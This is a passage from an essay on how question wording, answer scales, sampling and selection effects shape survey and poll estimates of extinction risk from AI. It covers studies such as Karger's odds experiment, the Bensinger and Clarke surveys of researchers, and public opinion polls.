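Even if every researcher had replied to the ESPAI, its results would still depend on how the team asked for a number. Few people have a probability of human extinction in mind before someone asks. Most work one out on the spot, and the questionnaire can affect their answer.

### Odds instead of percentages

The largest effect of this kind came from a side project of the XPT, a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the institute wanted to compare the tournament's participants with ordinary people, so they put the same questions to 912 college graduates from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

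The team later surveyed the same group again using a different form. It began with ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then estimated the chance of each catastrophe by filling in the X in "1-in-X". Their estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude.

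| Median estimate | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The graduates' first answers had not looked odd. They fell between the superforecasters' and the experts', so if the graduates' percentages meant so little, the other groups' might too.

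Karger discussed the result in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The second form asked for odds, included very rare events for comparison, and repeated a question people had already answered. The team did not randomly assign people to the forms, so nobody can tell how much each change mattered. A later round suggests that the comparison events mattered a good deal. When the team removed the least likely ones, several people gave the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they might be badly miscalibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low.

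The odds format may have contributed too. In an experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people rated the same risk about 30 percentage points higher when they saw it as "1 in x" than as a percentage. If 1 in 1,000 feels more dangerous than 0.1%, someone who wants to describe a slight danger will name a smaller chance when answering in odds. But the effect seemed to shrink at 0.1%, the smallest risk in that experiment, so the format alone probably can't explain a 600,000-fold difference.

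A better test would randomly assign some people to see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others to see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. Nobody appears to have published such a test for extinction risk, or any replication of the original result. As of 2024, Karger's team had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts.

The lower estimates are also hard to believe. If the risk of extinction from all causes were 1 in 15 million between now and 2100, and continued at the same rate afterwards, humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts roughly one million years, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 13,000 over the same period, and humans, unlike other mammals, have nuclear weapons. The second form probably pushed people's answers far too low, though that doesn't mean their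 original 5% was correct.

### Whether researchers mean 5% when they write it

Critics of the ESPAI have used this experiment to argue that many researchers who write 5% think the risk is closer to one in a million. They blame anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever numbers a question brings to mind. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so a researcher who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but possible might write 5% because it looks small by comparison.

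Katja Grace replied in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to give a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%. Grace accepts that many of the survey's 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but this wouldn't affect the median. The higher answers are also hard to explain this way, because if researchers who wrote 5% meant less than 1%, it's unclear what those who wrote 10% or 50% meant.

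Grace also doubts that the lower estimates would last. People who think about AI risk for long enough will come across other examples of rare events. If such examples lowered everyone's estimates, the researchers who had thought most about the subject should give the lowest ones, but in the ESPAI their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher. Grace adds that the effect is extreme, that she knows of only one observation of it, and that answers given after seeing such examples may be no more reliable than ordinary ones.

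The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the researcher has a precise figure in mind and rounds it. Someone who has only a feeling that the risk is low could pick any number that sounds low. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan replied as an optimist and, when pressed on whether that meant zero, said "maybe like 15%". Khan may have meant exactly that, but many people would call 15% pessimistic.

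The point about higher answers is much stronger. If every researcher who gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance in 2023 really meant one in a million, the median would fall from 5% to one in a million, but 38% of researchers would still put the chance at 10% or more. The mean would probably fall only from 9% to between 7% and 8%, because the low answers contribute little to it. To dismiss the concern, critics would have to show that researchers who answered 20% or 50% also meant a tiny chance.

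### A similar effect among clinicians

Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, compared two answer scales for judging the risk of harm to others. They asked 191 young adults, mostly students, to read 32 descriptions of psychiatric patients and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years, whether the patient was dangerous, and whether to force treatment if the patient refused it. About half gave the probability of harm on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The others had a scale with several extra options below 10% and a top option of "greater than 40%".

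| | Steps of 10 | Extra small options |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Answers of 10% or less | 11% | 68% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 37% | 31% |
| Patients judged to need forced treatment | 49% | 40% |
| Median probability at which participants switched to "dangerous" | 60% | 20% |

The "greater than 40%" option alone would have lowered the average, but it doesn't explain why so many more answers were at or below 10%. Participants seem to have paid more attention to an answer's position on the scale than to its number. In both groups, the typical participant began to call patients dangerous about 60% of the way along the scale.

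The two groups still ranked the patients in almost the same order of risk, with a correlation of 0.95, and their decisions about danger and treatment differed far less than the probabilities they gave. A survey of AI researchers could likewise be a good measure of which outcomes they think more likely, or of whether their concern has grown between two rounds that used the same form, even if it is a poor measure of the absolute risk they perceive.

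Specialists show the effect too, which counts against the suggestion that experts are protected because they already have considered opinions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) repeated the comparison with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, using summaries of real cases. These clinicians also gave lower probabilities when the scale had more small options, and instruction in making such judgments did not remove the effect.

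The averages in the 1994 experiment differed by a factor of less than four. If the ESPAI's format exaggerated researchers' estimates that much, correcting for it would lower their 5% to about 1.4%, which is still a serious chance of disaster.

Some changes in the form of a question make no detectable difference. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public when AI might have experiences of its own. Some respondents gave a probability for a fixed year, and others gave the year by which the probability would reach a fixed level. Their answers did not differ significantly. The ESPAI team has found that such choices do matter for several of its own topics, and it still uses more than one version of those questions.

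### Asking for one greatest worry

Researchers answering an open question have no numerical scale to anchor on. In the University College London survey described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

O'Donovan's team identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online research archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 it emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, offering no payment. About 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% completed it, and 4.3% (4,260 people) were included in the analysis. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, but Grace quotes 4%. The ESPAI's 15% response rate counts everyone who answered at least one question, so the comparable figure for O'Donovan's survey is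 at most 7.6%. Most researchers are missing from both surveys, and O'Donovan's team expects some self-selection among those who replied.

Researchers wrote 3,718 answers to the question about their greatest worry. The team sorted them into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. With so many categories, each was bound to be small, and even the largest, malicious use of AI, had 10.6%. Misuse had 9.9%, misinformation 8.8% and the effect on jobs 7.1%.

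The team counted four categories separately from existential risk that overlap with what the ESPAI asks about: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). It put one researcher's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment, although the ESPAI explicitly asks about severe disempowerment. All five categories together contain at most 12% of the answers, and probably fewer, because some answers may be in two of them. Grouping answers can also raise the totals for other concerns. Nearly 25% mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

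Even the original 3.4% doesn't contradict a median of 5%. Suppose 100 researchers all give extinction a 5% chance and are all certain that AI will spread false information. If they worry most about what they expect to happen, a survey that asks for their biggest worry will accurately report that 0% chose existential risk, and a survey that asks for the probability of extinction will accurately report a median of 5%.

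The surveys also differ in what they ask respondents to assume. In the ESPAI, researchers answer the question on extremely bad outcomes assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist. O'Donovan's team did not ask respondents to assume this, and 24% of them disagreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, is inevitable. Among respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

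The open question raises a problem for anyone who takes the 5% literally. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. If researchers believed this and worried in proportion, many more of them would have named extinction. Perhaps they worry more about harms that are already happening, as people normally do. They may also have been thinking of something milder than extinction when they answered the ESPAI, or may not have held their estimates very firmly.

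O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% agreed AGI was inevitable, although they didn't define AGI. They also recommend that policymakers concentrate on present harms instead of speculating about future ones. A question about people's greatest worry can't support that recommendation, because it doesn't measure how likely or severe they think the other dangers are.

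They criticize the ESPAI because asking researchers for forecasts implies that they have special access to the future and conceals how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The first point is reasonable, and Grace's team, which runs the ESPAI, gives similar warnings. The second is less convincing, since the team publishes the whole spread of answers, which is very wide.

### A forecast about votes, reported as a probability

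Researchers can also misdescribe a question when they report the answers. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

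The institute asked participants to predict what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. It first reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of that scenario happening. But a predicted share of the vote is different from a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning.

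The relation between the two numbers depends on how far a participant trusts the panel:

expected share of votes = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the participant's probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of the panel the participant expects to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* is the share they expect to vote that way if it isn't. Suppose a participant thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The participant should predict that 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, of the panel will vote "rapid".

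The same prediction can therefore come from different beliefs. With those values of *a* and *b*, a prediction of 23% implies a probability of about 19%. But if the participant expected only 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress, and nobody to see it when there was none, 23% would imply a probability of about 38%.

In November 2025, after readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the question ran to more than three pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster who took part admitted answering it as an ordinary probability. If others did the same, the 23% is an average of answers to two different questions.

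The institute had a good reason for its unusual wording. People may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. The institute could have asked for a plain probability first and the expected vote second, which would have given it a direct estimate as well as a forecast it could score. Karger also objected that critics were focusing too much on one of 18 questions, when several kinds of evidence supported each of the report's main findings.

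Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and respondents who expected less progress still had to choose it. Fast progress in 2026 has made that scenario look less ambitious, at least for software, but the survey still had no option for people who expected AI to stall.

### What polls of the public measure

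Polls of the public differ even more, because most of them don't ask for a number. In YouGov's poll of October 2025, 53% of American adults said that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In an earlier poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, people had to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, and only about 4% chose AI. In Britain, people surveyed by the polling company Public First put the chance of extinction from AI at 9%, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list compiled by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development.

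| What people had to give | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely AI is to destroy humanity, in words | American adults, 2025 | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely |
| The likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities poll | About 4% chose AI |
| A probability of extinction from AI | British public | 9% |
| A probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | American college graduates | Median of 2% |
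| Odds of extinction from AI by 2100, after examples | The same graduates | Median of 1 in 30 million |

The same person can give both answers. Someone who thinks AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and nuclear war slightly more likely, would be among the 53% in the first row but not the 4% in the second. If everybody thought this, the figures would be 100% and 0%. Campaigners could therefore use the first row to argue that most people are frightened of AI, or the second to argue that hardly anyone is.

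A question about AI alone prompts people to consider how bad AI might be. If they are asked to choose between several causes, they also think about the alternatives, but the survey records only their top choice. Asking about AI alone helps show whether people would accept the idea that AI is dangerous, while asking them to choose is better for finding out whether AI is the danger they would want a government to deal with first. Neither question gives the public's estimate of the risk, and people may choose the danger that worries them most even if they think another is more likely.

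A verbal answer such as "somewhat likely" might mean 5% to one person and 60% to another. The 53% who chose the upper two answers could therefore include people who give extinction a lower chance than some who chose "not very likely" did. "Destroy humanity" is also vague, and some respondents may have been thinking of social collapse or the loss of human values.

Even the option to say "don't know" can create a difference between groups. O'Donovan's team compared the academic researchers it surveyed with a poll of the British public on whether AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work. 47% of the researchers said yes, compared with 37% of the public. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about 49% of each group said yes.

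Other differences are too large to explain in this way. In the same survey, 9% of researchers said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 poll. When asked to select harms from a list, however, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next most common choice was worse customer service, a concern that few people would raise unprompted.

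Most of the polls from 2026 ask about the pace of AI development. All five polls that Hendrix compared found that a majority thought it was too fast or should slow down, so the direction of opinion doesn't depend on any one pollster's wording. The share varied from 55% to 77%, so if one poll found 60% and a later poll with a different question found 70%, that wouldn't show that opinion had changed.

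### Opt-in panels

Many polls use opt-in online panels, made up of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small payments. In a probability sample, by contrast, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a country's home addresses. Pollsters who use opt-in panels don't know how likely each person was to join. They correct for this by setting quotas or weighting the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region.

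These corrections can't remove differences the pollster hasn't measured. People who spend hours on survey websites may use AI more than others of the same age and education, or may fear it more because it could replace their online work. Suppose that 40% of a panel but only 25% of the population use AI every day, and that 40% of daily users think AI is likely to destroy humanity, compared with 60% of everyone else. The panel would show 52%, and the true figure would be 55%. The numbers are invented, but a fairly large imbalance like this one might move a result by a few points, whereas changing the question can move it by dozens.

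Careless answers are a second problem, because people paid to finish surveys have a reason to rush. The size of the distortion depends on how common an answer really is. If 10% of respondents choose at random among five causes of extinction, they add two percentage points to each cause, so a reported 4% for AI could come from a true share of about 2%. But if the same 10% choose at random among four degrees of likelihood, half of them pick one of the top two, and a reported 53% would barely change. Attention checks are therefore most important when a pollster reports that a small minority holds an unusual opinion.

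Selecting attentive people can also make a sample less representative. LEAP's public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, with their answers weighted to match the US population. They probably read long questions more carefully than a typical panel member would, but they may also know more about AI than the general public. LEAP finds that the public expects slower progress than experts do on 71% of its comparable forecasts, and if its public group is unusually knowledgeable, the true gap could be larger. Karger's 912 respondents were all college graduates, so they don't represent the public.

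### A sponsor's wording

An organisation that pays for a poll can influence the reported result by putting a frightening or reassuring statement before the question, offering uneven choices, or publishing only the results it likes. For example, a group that wants regulation might ask whether companies should have to prove that an AI system is safe before releasing it. A trade association might ask whether officials should be able to delay American AI while China moves ahead. Many people would say yes to the first question and no to the second, so each sponsor could claim public support.

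If the pollster publishes the full questionnaire, readers can check for slanted wording by considering whether an opponent of the sponsor would have accepted the question, without guessing at the sponsor's motives. Better still, two organisations with opposite views could agree on the wording in advance, or each write a version for a random half of the same sample. The difference between the two halves' answers would then measure how much the wording mattered.

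Selective quotation is harder to notice, because every number can be correct. Someone who wants to play down the danger can quote O'Donovan's 3% as if it were the share of researchers who think AI could cause extinction. PauseAI's entry for the 2023 ESPAI makes the risk look higher by giving the averages, which range from 14% to 19.4% depending on the question, without the medians of 5% and 10%. Anyone who relied on that entry would think the typical researcher's estimate was two or three times as high as the survey found.

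## Surveys of people who work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk have usually read more of the arguments about it than anyone else. They also chose the work, often because those arguments worried them, so their survey answers reflect both expertise and selection. In 2021, two surveys of overlapping groups produced medians that differed by a factor of three, which gives a rough idea of how much such a figure depends on who answers and what they are asked.

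### Two surveys in 2021

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a two-question survey to about 117 people in May 2021. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Forty-four people (38%) replied.

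Both questions asked for the chance that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, which is usually called misalignment.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*) sent a survey to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies (56%). They left out OpenAI and DeepMind but invited people from the other four organisations on Bensinger's list and from at least eight more. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%.

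| | Bensinger's misalignment question | Clarke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The future is drastically less valuable than it could have been | Extinction, or permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential |
| Causes that count | Misalignment | Any human decision about AI, including misuse and war |
| Form of answer | Any number | One of 33 options |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |

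Judging by the causes alone, the gap should run in the opposite direction. The survey by Clarke's team covered nearly every misalignment disaster as well as other kinds of disaster, so a person who answered both surveys consistently should have given Clarke's team the higher number.

### Why the medians differed

Respondents from MIRI were far more pessimistic than the other respondents. The five who worked there gave misalignment a median probability of 70% and a mean of 80%. They made up 19% of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked. In the survey by Clarke's team, only one of the 43 people who named an employer (2%) worked at MIRI.

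In Bensinger's survey, the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI had a mean of 28%. Adding the five from MIRI raises it to 37%. If MIRI's share of respondents had been 2%, the mean would have been 29%, compared with 23% in the other survey. So MIRI's larger share accounts for more than half of the gap between the means. It explains much less of the gap between the medians, because a few very high answers hardly move a median. The 22 people from other organisations still had a median of 26%.

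The other differences in the invitation lists don't obviously help explain the results. Bensinger invited people at OpenAI, but respondents who said they worked there gave a mean of only 21%, so leaving them out would have raised his result.

The definition of the outcome could explain more. A future that is "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might still be a good one, whereas "existential catastrophe" makes many people think of extinction, even when the definition is broader. Some of Bensinger's respondents said how much their answers depended on interpretation. One who had answered 50% for misalignment would have said about 15% on a narrower reading, and another would have dropped from 56% to 38%.

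Bensinger left the threshold vague because he expected most AI disasters to destroy nearly all of the future's value, so the exact cut-off wouldn't matter. He would have counted a loss of 10% of that value. The philosopher Toby Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for cases where very little of humanity's potential remains. Someone who saw a 10% chance of losing nearly all of the future's value and another 20% chance of losing a fifth of it could answer 30% under Bensinger's definition and 10% under Ord's.

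The answer scale could also explain the gap. Clarke's team offered 33 options, with fourteen below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and two above 90%. The middle option was 20%. Bensinger thought that so many small options made low answers look normal. Slovic and Monahan's participants seemed to choose answers by their position on the scale. If the researchers did the same, one who felt that the risk belonged 30% of the way up would have typed 30% into Bensinger's blank box but picked the tenth option on Clarke's scale, which was 5%. People who think about these risks for a living may already have had a figure in mind, which would have weakened the effect.

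Bensinger's high estimate was well known and may also have influenced respondents. Some had probably seen the online discussion that led to the survey, where he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than 10% to a claim close to his question on safety research. But only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did so. His colleagues at MIRI were not heavily overrepresented either, making up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

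Most of the other people familiar with the field who published forecasts made the opposite mistake. Five of the six guessed too low a median for the safety-research question. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, one forecaster expected a median of about 5% among respondents outside MIRI. Even people in the field evidently had a poor idea of what their colleagues believed.

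The definition and the answer scale are the most likely causes of the remaining gap, because either could change a person's answer by a factor of three. But the surveys differed in several ways at once, and both had few enough respondents that chance could have affected the results. To separate the causes, researchers would have had to split one group at random and give each half a different form.

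Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, called Bensinger's numbers "ridiculously non-robust". He told readers not to cite the survey as showing that experts predict a 30% chance of doom. The answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%, and many respondents said theirs might change if they thought for longer. Shah's warning applies equally to quoting the 10% as the field's real opinion.

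### The 2026 summit survey

The more recent survey, taken at the February 2026 summit on existential security, had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. Nobody gave less than 5%, which is the median among the AI researchers in the ESPAI.

This doesn't show whether concern has grown since 2021, because the questions differed. The summit question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. The 2021 surveys set no deadline, although Clarke's team also asked about the following 50 years and got a median of 5%. The meaning of "disempowerment" was also unclear. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human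 preferences still shaped the future after humans in their present form had gone.

The sample included only people whom the organisers invited, who chose to come, who took the survey, and who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who shared a particular set of ideas, asked them to read memos by leading members of the same circle, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

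An organiser replied that attendees had voted on which memos to feature, that many had considered the questions long before, and that many had probably answered before reading much. This is a reasonable defence against the complaint about the memos, which mostly concerned how to divide resources between different risks, but not against the complaint about invitations. The organiser largely accepted that an event on existential risk would attract people of this kind.

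Attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, and only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas most in need of significantly more money. Policy and advocacy ranked much higher. People who exaggerated the danger to raise money for technical research would be unlikely to answer this way, though some attendees may have worked in the areas they favoured.

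### How a field selects its members

Suppose 1,000 people read an argument that AI could cause human extinction, and it convinces 20% of them. Of those 200, 80% go on to work on the problem. Of the 800 who aren't convinced, 10% do so anyway, perhaps because the research interests them.

| | Readers | Stay in the field | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Not convinced | 800 | 80 | 720 |
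| Share convinced | 20% | 67% | 5% |

A survey of the 240 who stayed would find that two thirds were convinced, even if they all answered a perfectly worded question honestly. No one in the example has changed their mind or yielded to social pressure.

The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds among those who stay = odds among all readers × ratio of the staying rates

The odds that a reader is convinced are 1 to 4. Convinced readers are eight times as likely to stay, so the odds in the field are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. The same formula works in reverse. At least half of the respondents to the summit survey put the risk at 25% or more. If exactly half did, and they were eight times as likely to be in the sample, only about 11% of everyone who had considered the subject would have put the risk that high. The factor of eight is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

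Two mathematicians are recent examples of the two kinds of entrant in the table. Jacob Tsimerman resembles the 160, and Gowers resembles the 80. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone, and he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. He founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety and invited Gowers to join its advisory panel. Gowers accepted, although he was less concerned and didn't know how worried he ought to be.

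Specialists and other researchers gave different estimates long before the recent surveys. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that in Müller and Bostrom's survey, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 20%, compared with about 7% for people in ordinary technical research.

To join the field, people must also think that the work can help, so someone who considers disaster certain has as little reason to join as someone who considers it impossible. Clarke's team asked how high the risk would be if people associated with effective altruism and similar movements did no more work on AI safety and governance. The mean estimate rose from 23% to 32%, so respondents on average thought this work would remove more than a quarter of the risk. Selection probably raises the field's estimates overall, but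 it also keeps out some of the most pessimistic people.

None of this is evidence that the argument is wrong. The 200 readers it convinced may be the ones who understood it, or the ones who missed a flaw. The field ends up with 160 believers and 80 doubters either way, so the two-thirds majority doesn't help anyone decide whether the argument is sound. The same filter operates in fields whose main claims are true. For example, people who reject evolution seldom become evolutionary biologists.

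Tracking how people's views change after they join the field would be more informative. If an argument is sound, more people should switch from doubt to belief than from belief to doubt as the 80 doubters and 160 believers learn more, though pressure from colleagues could have the same effect. Clarke and colleagues did find that people in the field revise their opinions. 69% of their respondents thought the best-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI quickly takes over the world, was less likely than they had in their first year in the field. They may have become less worried overall, or have decided that some other disaster was likely to come first.

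### Why sceptics can seem not to have engaged

The economist Philip Trammell described a subtler version of this filter in his essay "But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?", which Noosphere89 (2025) quoted at length in a post of the same title. Trammell models how compelling an argument seems to someone as its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who find the opening argument weak stop listening. The others hear the replies to common objections, and some of them stop too. After several rounds, most of the people who know the advanced arguments believe the conclusion, because hardly anyone else stayed long enough to hear them.

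The effect is stronger when an argument has many steps. Suppose it has five, and 80% of the people who reach each step accept it and go on to the next. Of 1,000 readers, about 328 will accept all five steps, and about two thirds will have rejected one. But whichever step a sceptic rejected, four out of five people who considered that step accepted it. Believers can therefore truthfully say that most people who considered each objection rejected it.

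A commenter on the post, Raemon, described becoming more worried about AI risk over four years, partly because of replies from critics such as the economist Robin Hanson. The critics seemed to Raemon not to understand or address the main points. Raemon may well have been right, but the 328 believers in the example would probably have the same impression of every critic, since they had already accepted the step each critic rejected. Noosphere89 replied that bad counterarguments are some evidence for a claim, but only limited evidence when this filter applies.

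An implausible first step can even protect the rest of an argument from criticism, because if most critics reject that step, few will examine the later ones. Another writer quoted there, 1a3orn, compared this to email scams with obviously false stories, which drive away suspicious people before they can waste the scammer's time. This can happen to an argument even when everyone involved is sincere.

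People who hold unusual beliefs tend to be much harder to persuade than Trammell's model implies, as a commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* pointed out. If believers were just people who had happened to accept every step so far, one more good objection should persuade many of them to give up the belief. In the five-step example, a sixth step would remove another 66. Actual believers may have better reasons than the model allows, or be subject to other influences, such as motivated reasoning or loyalty to colleagues.

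People who work on AI risk also don't seem to have all followed the same chain of reasoning. Clarke's team asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of several scenarios for how it happened. Every scenario got an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. This could mean that several independent arguments lead to the same conclusion, or that people settled on the conclusion first and disagree about the reasons.

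### Whether the arguments are selected too

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, extended the idea from people to arguments in 2023. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10% and thought estimates of 70% or 80% within people's lifetimes were probably wrong. He pointed out that a small and clever community had spent years developing arguments for AI risk, while no comparable community had spent years looking for arguments against it. Even a fair-minded person who read everything available would therefore find the arguments for AI risk better developed.

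One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics. Believers write most of the detailed work on proofs of God's existence, because people who find the proofs absurd rarely spend a career refuting them. Similarly, someone who thinks the risk from AI is below one in a million will work on something else. If such people had to spend years on the subject, their objections might become much stronger.

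Bensinger replied that the number of arguments on one side proves nothing by itself. People would also produce many arguments for AI risk if the risk were real and the arguments good. To discount the arguments, a critic needs a model of the people who produce them, or of what leads those people to do so. Otherwise nobody could make a strong case for anything, because arguing at length would count against them.

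Bensinger then offered such a model. MIRI's founders wanted to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and Eliezer Yudkowsky became worried only after examining the assumption that it would turn out well. Peter Thiel, MIRI's first large donor, saw it as a group of technological optimists and stopped supporting it within a few years because he found it too gloomy. Bensinger also noted that machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on AI risk, and have social and financial reasons to argue that their field is safe. He considered selection a real but minor influence.

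Bensinger is right that a count of arguments is poor evidence without a model of where they came from, since people might have made the same arguments even if the conclusion were false. But his model is mostly about incentives, and selection can occur without them, as in Trammell's example, where nobody gains anything by believing. The story of MIRI's founders also doesn't explain who chose to join them later.

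The two men disagree most about how long it takes to find the best counterarguments. Suppose that each side of a debate has 20 good arguments to find, and that each year of full-time work uncovers half of those remaining. One side works full time and the other at a tenth of that rate. After ten years, the full-time side has found nearly all of its arguments and the other side has found 10. After 40 years, the other side has found about 19, and the full-time side's advantage is almost gone. Bensinger thinks the debate over AI has gone on long enough that anyone who looks can find most of the important arguments.

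Sempere's side can answer that much of this time went into shallow criticism. Bensinger himself said that critics may have made more attempts, but mostly the kind suited to winning a casual argument. If a good case against AI risk takes years of sustained work, critics may not have made one yet. A funder could test this by paying capable sceptics to develop one for several years, then asking people with no previous opinion to judge the results.

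### Pressure to give lower numbers in public

Selection probably raises the field's estimates, but concern for reputation can lower the ones people state in public. Bensinger suspected this before he ran his survey, arguing that a scientist who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds sober, while one who calls it likely sounds like a crank predicting the end of the world. People may also give lower estimates because they fear that an alarming number will cause panic or encourage a race to build AI first. Bensinger thought similar worries had led many scientists and institutions to understate the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020.

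One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled giving unusually low estimates of how soon advanced AI might arrive when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. The respondent did this unintentionally and noticed only after a couple of conversations. The respondent also felt uneasy about giving 65% in the survey to outcomes that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%, but did so anyway.

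If this pressure were strong, anonymous surveys should give higher figures than signed estimates. Bensinger's did, and a researcher who kept a database of published estimates ranked its results roughly fourth highest of about 15. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one by Clarke's team, produced notably lower figures, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation.

The pressure can push estimates up or down, depending on the audience. Bensinger said that some groups of friends within effective altruism would think a person foolish for worrying about AI at all, while others would think a person foolish for putting the risk below 90%. A moderate figure was probably the safest choice across the movement, although even 10% might sound crazy among academics.

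Some people already correct for these effects before they answer. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, said they found the arguments for a high risk fairly persuasive but lowered their estimate to around 5% because of worries like Sempere's. A reader who discounts that 5% for selection would make the same correction twice. Surveys could avoid this by asking respondents both for the estimate their own reasoning supports and for their estimate after allowing for other people's views and possible bias.

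Some insiders now state high estimates openly. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science posted that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the warning prompted a wave of public questions about such estimates. Shendruk objected that the number made the claim sound scientific when no data supported it. The post shows that concern for reputation doesn't stop everyone from giving a figure above 10%, but other researchers may still be reluctant to say 50%.

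### Familiarity and concern

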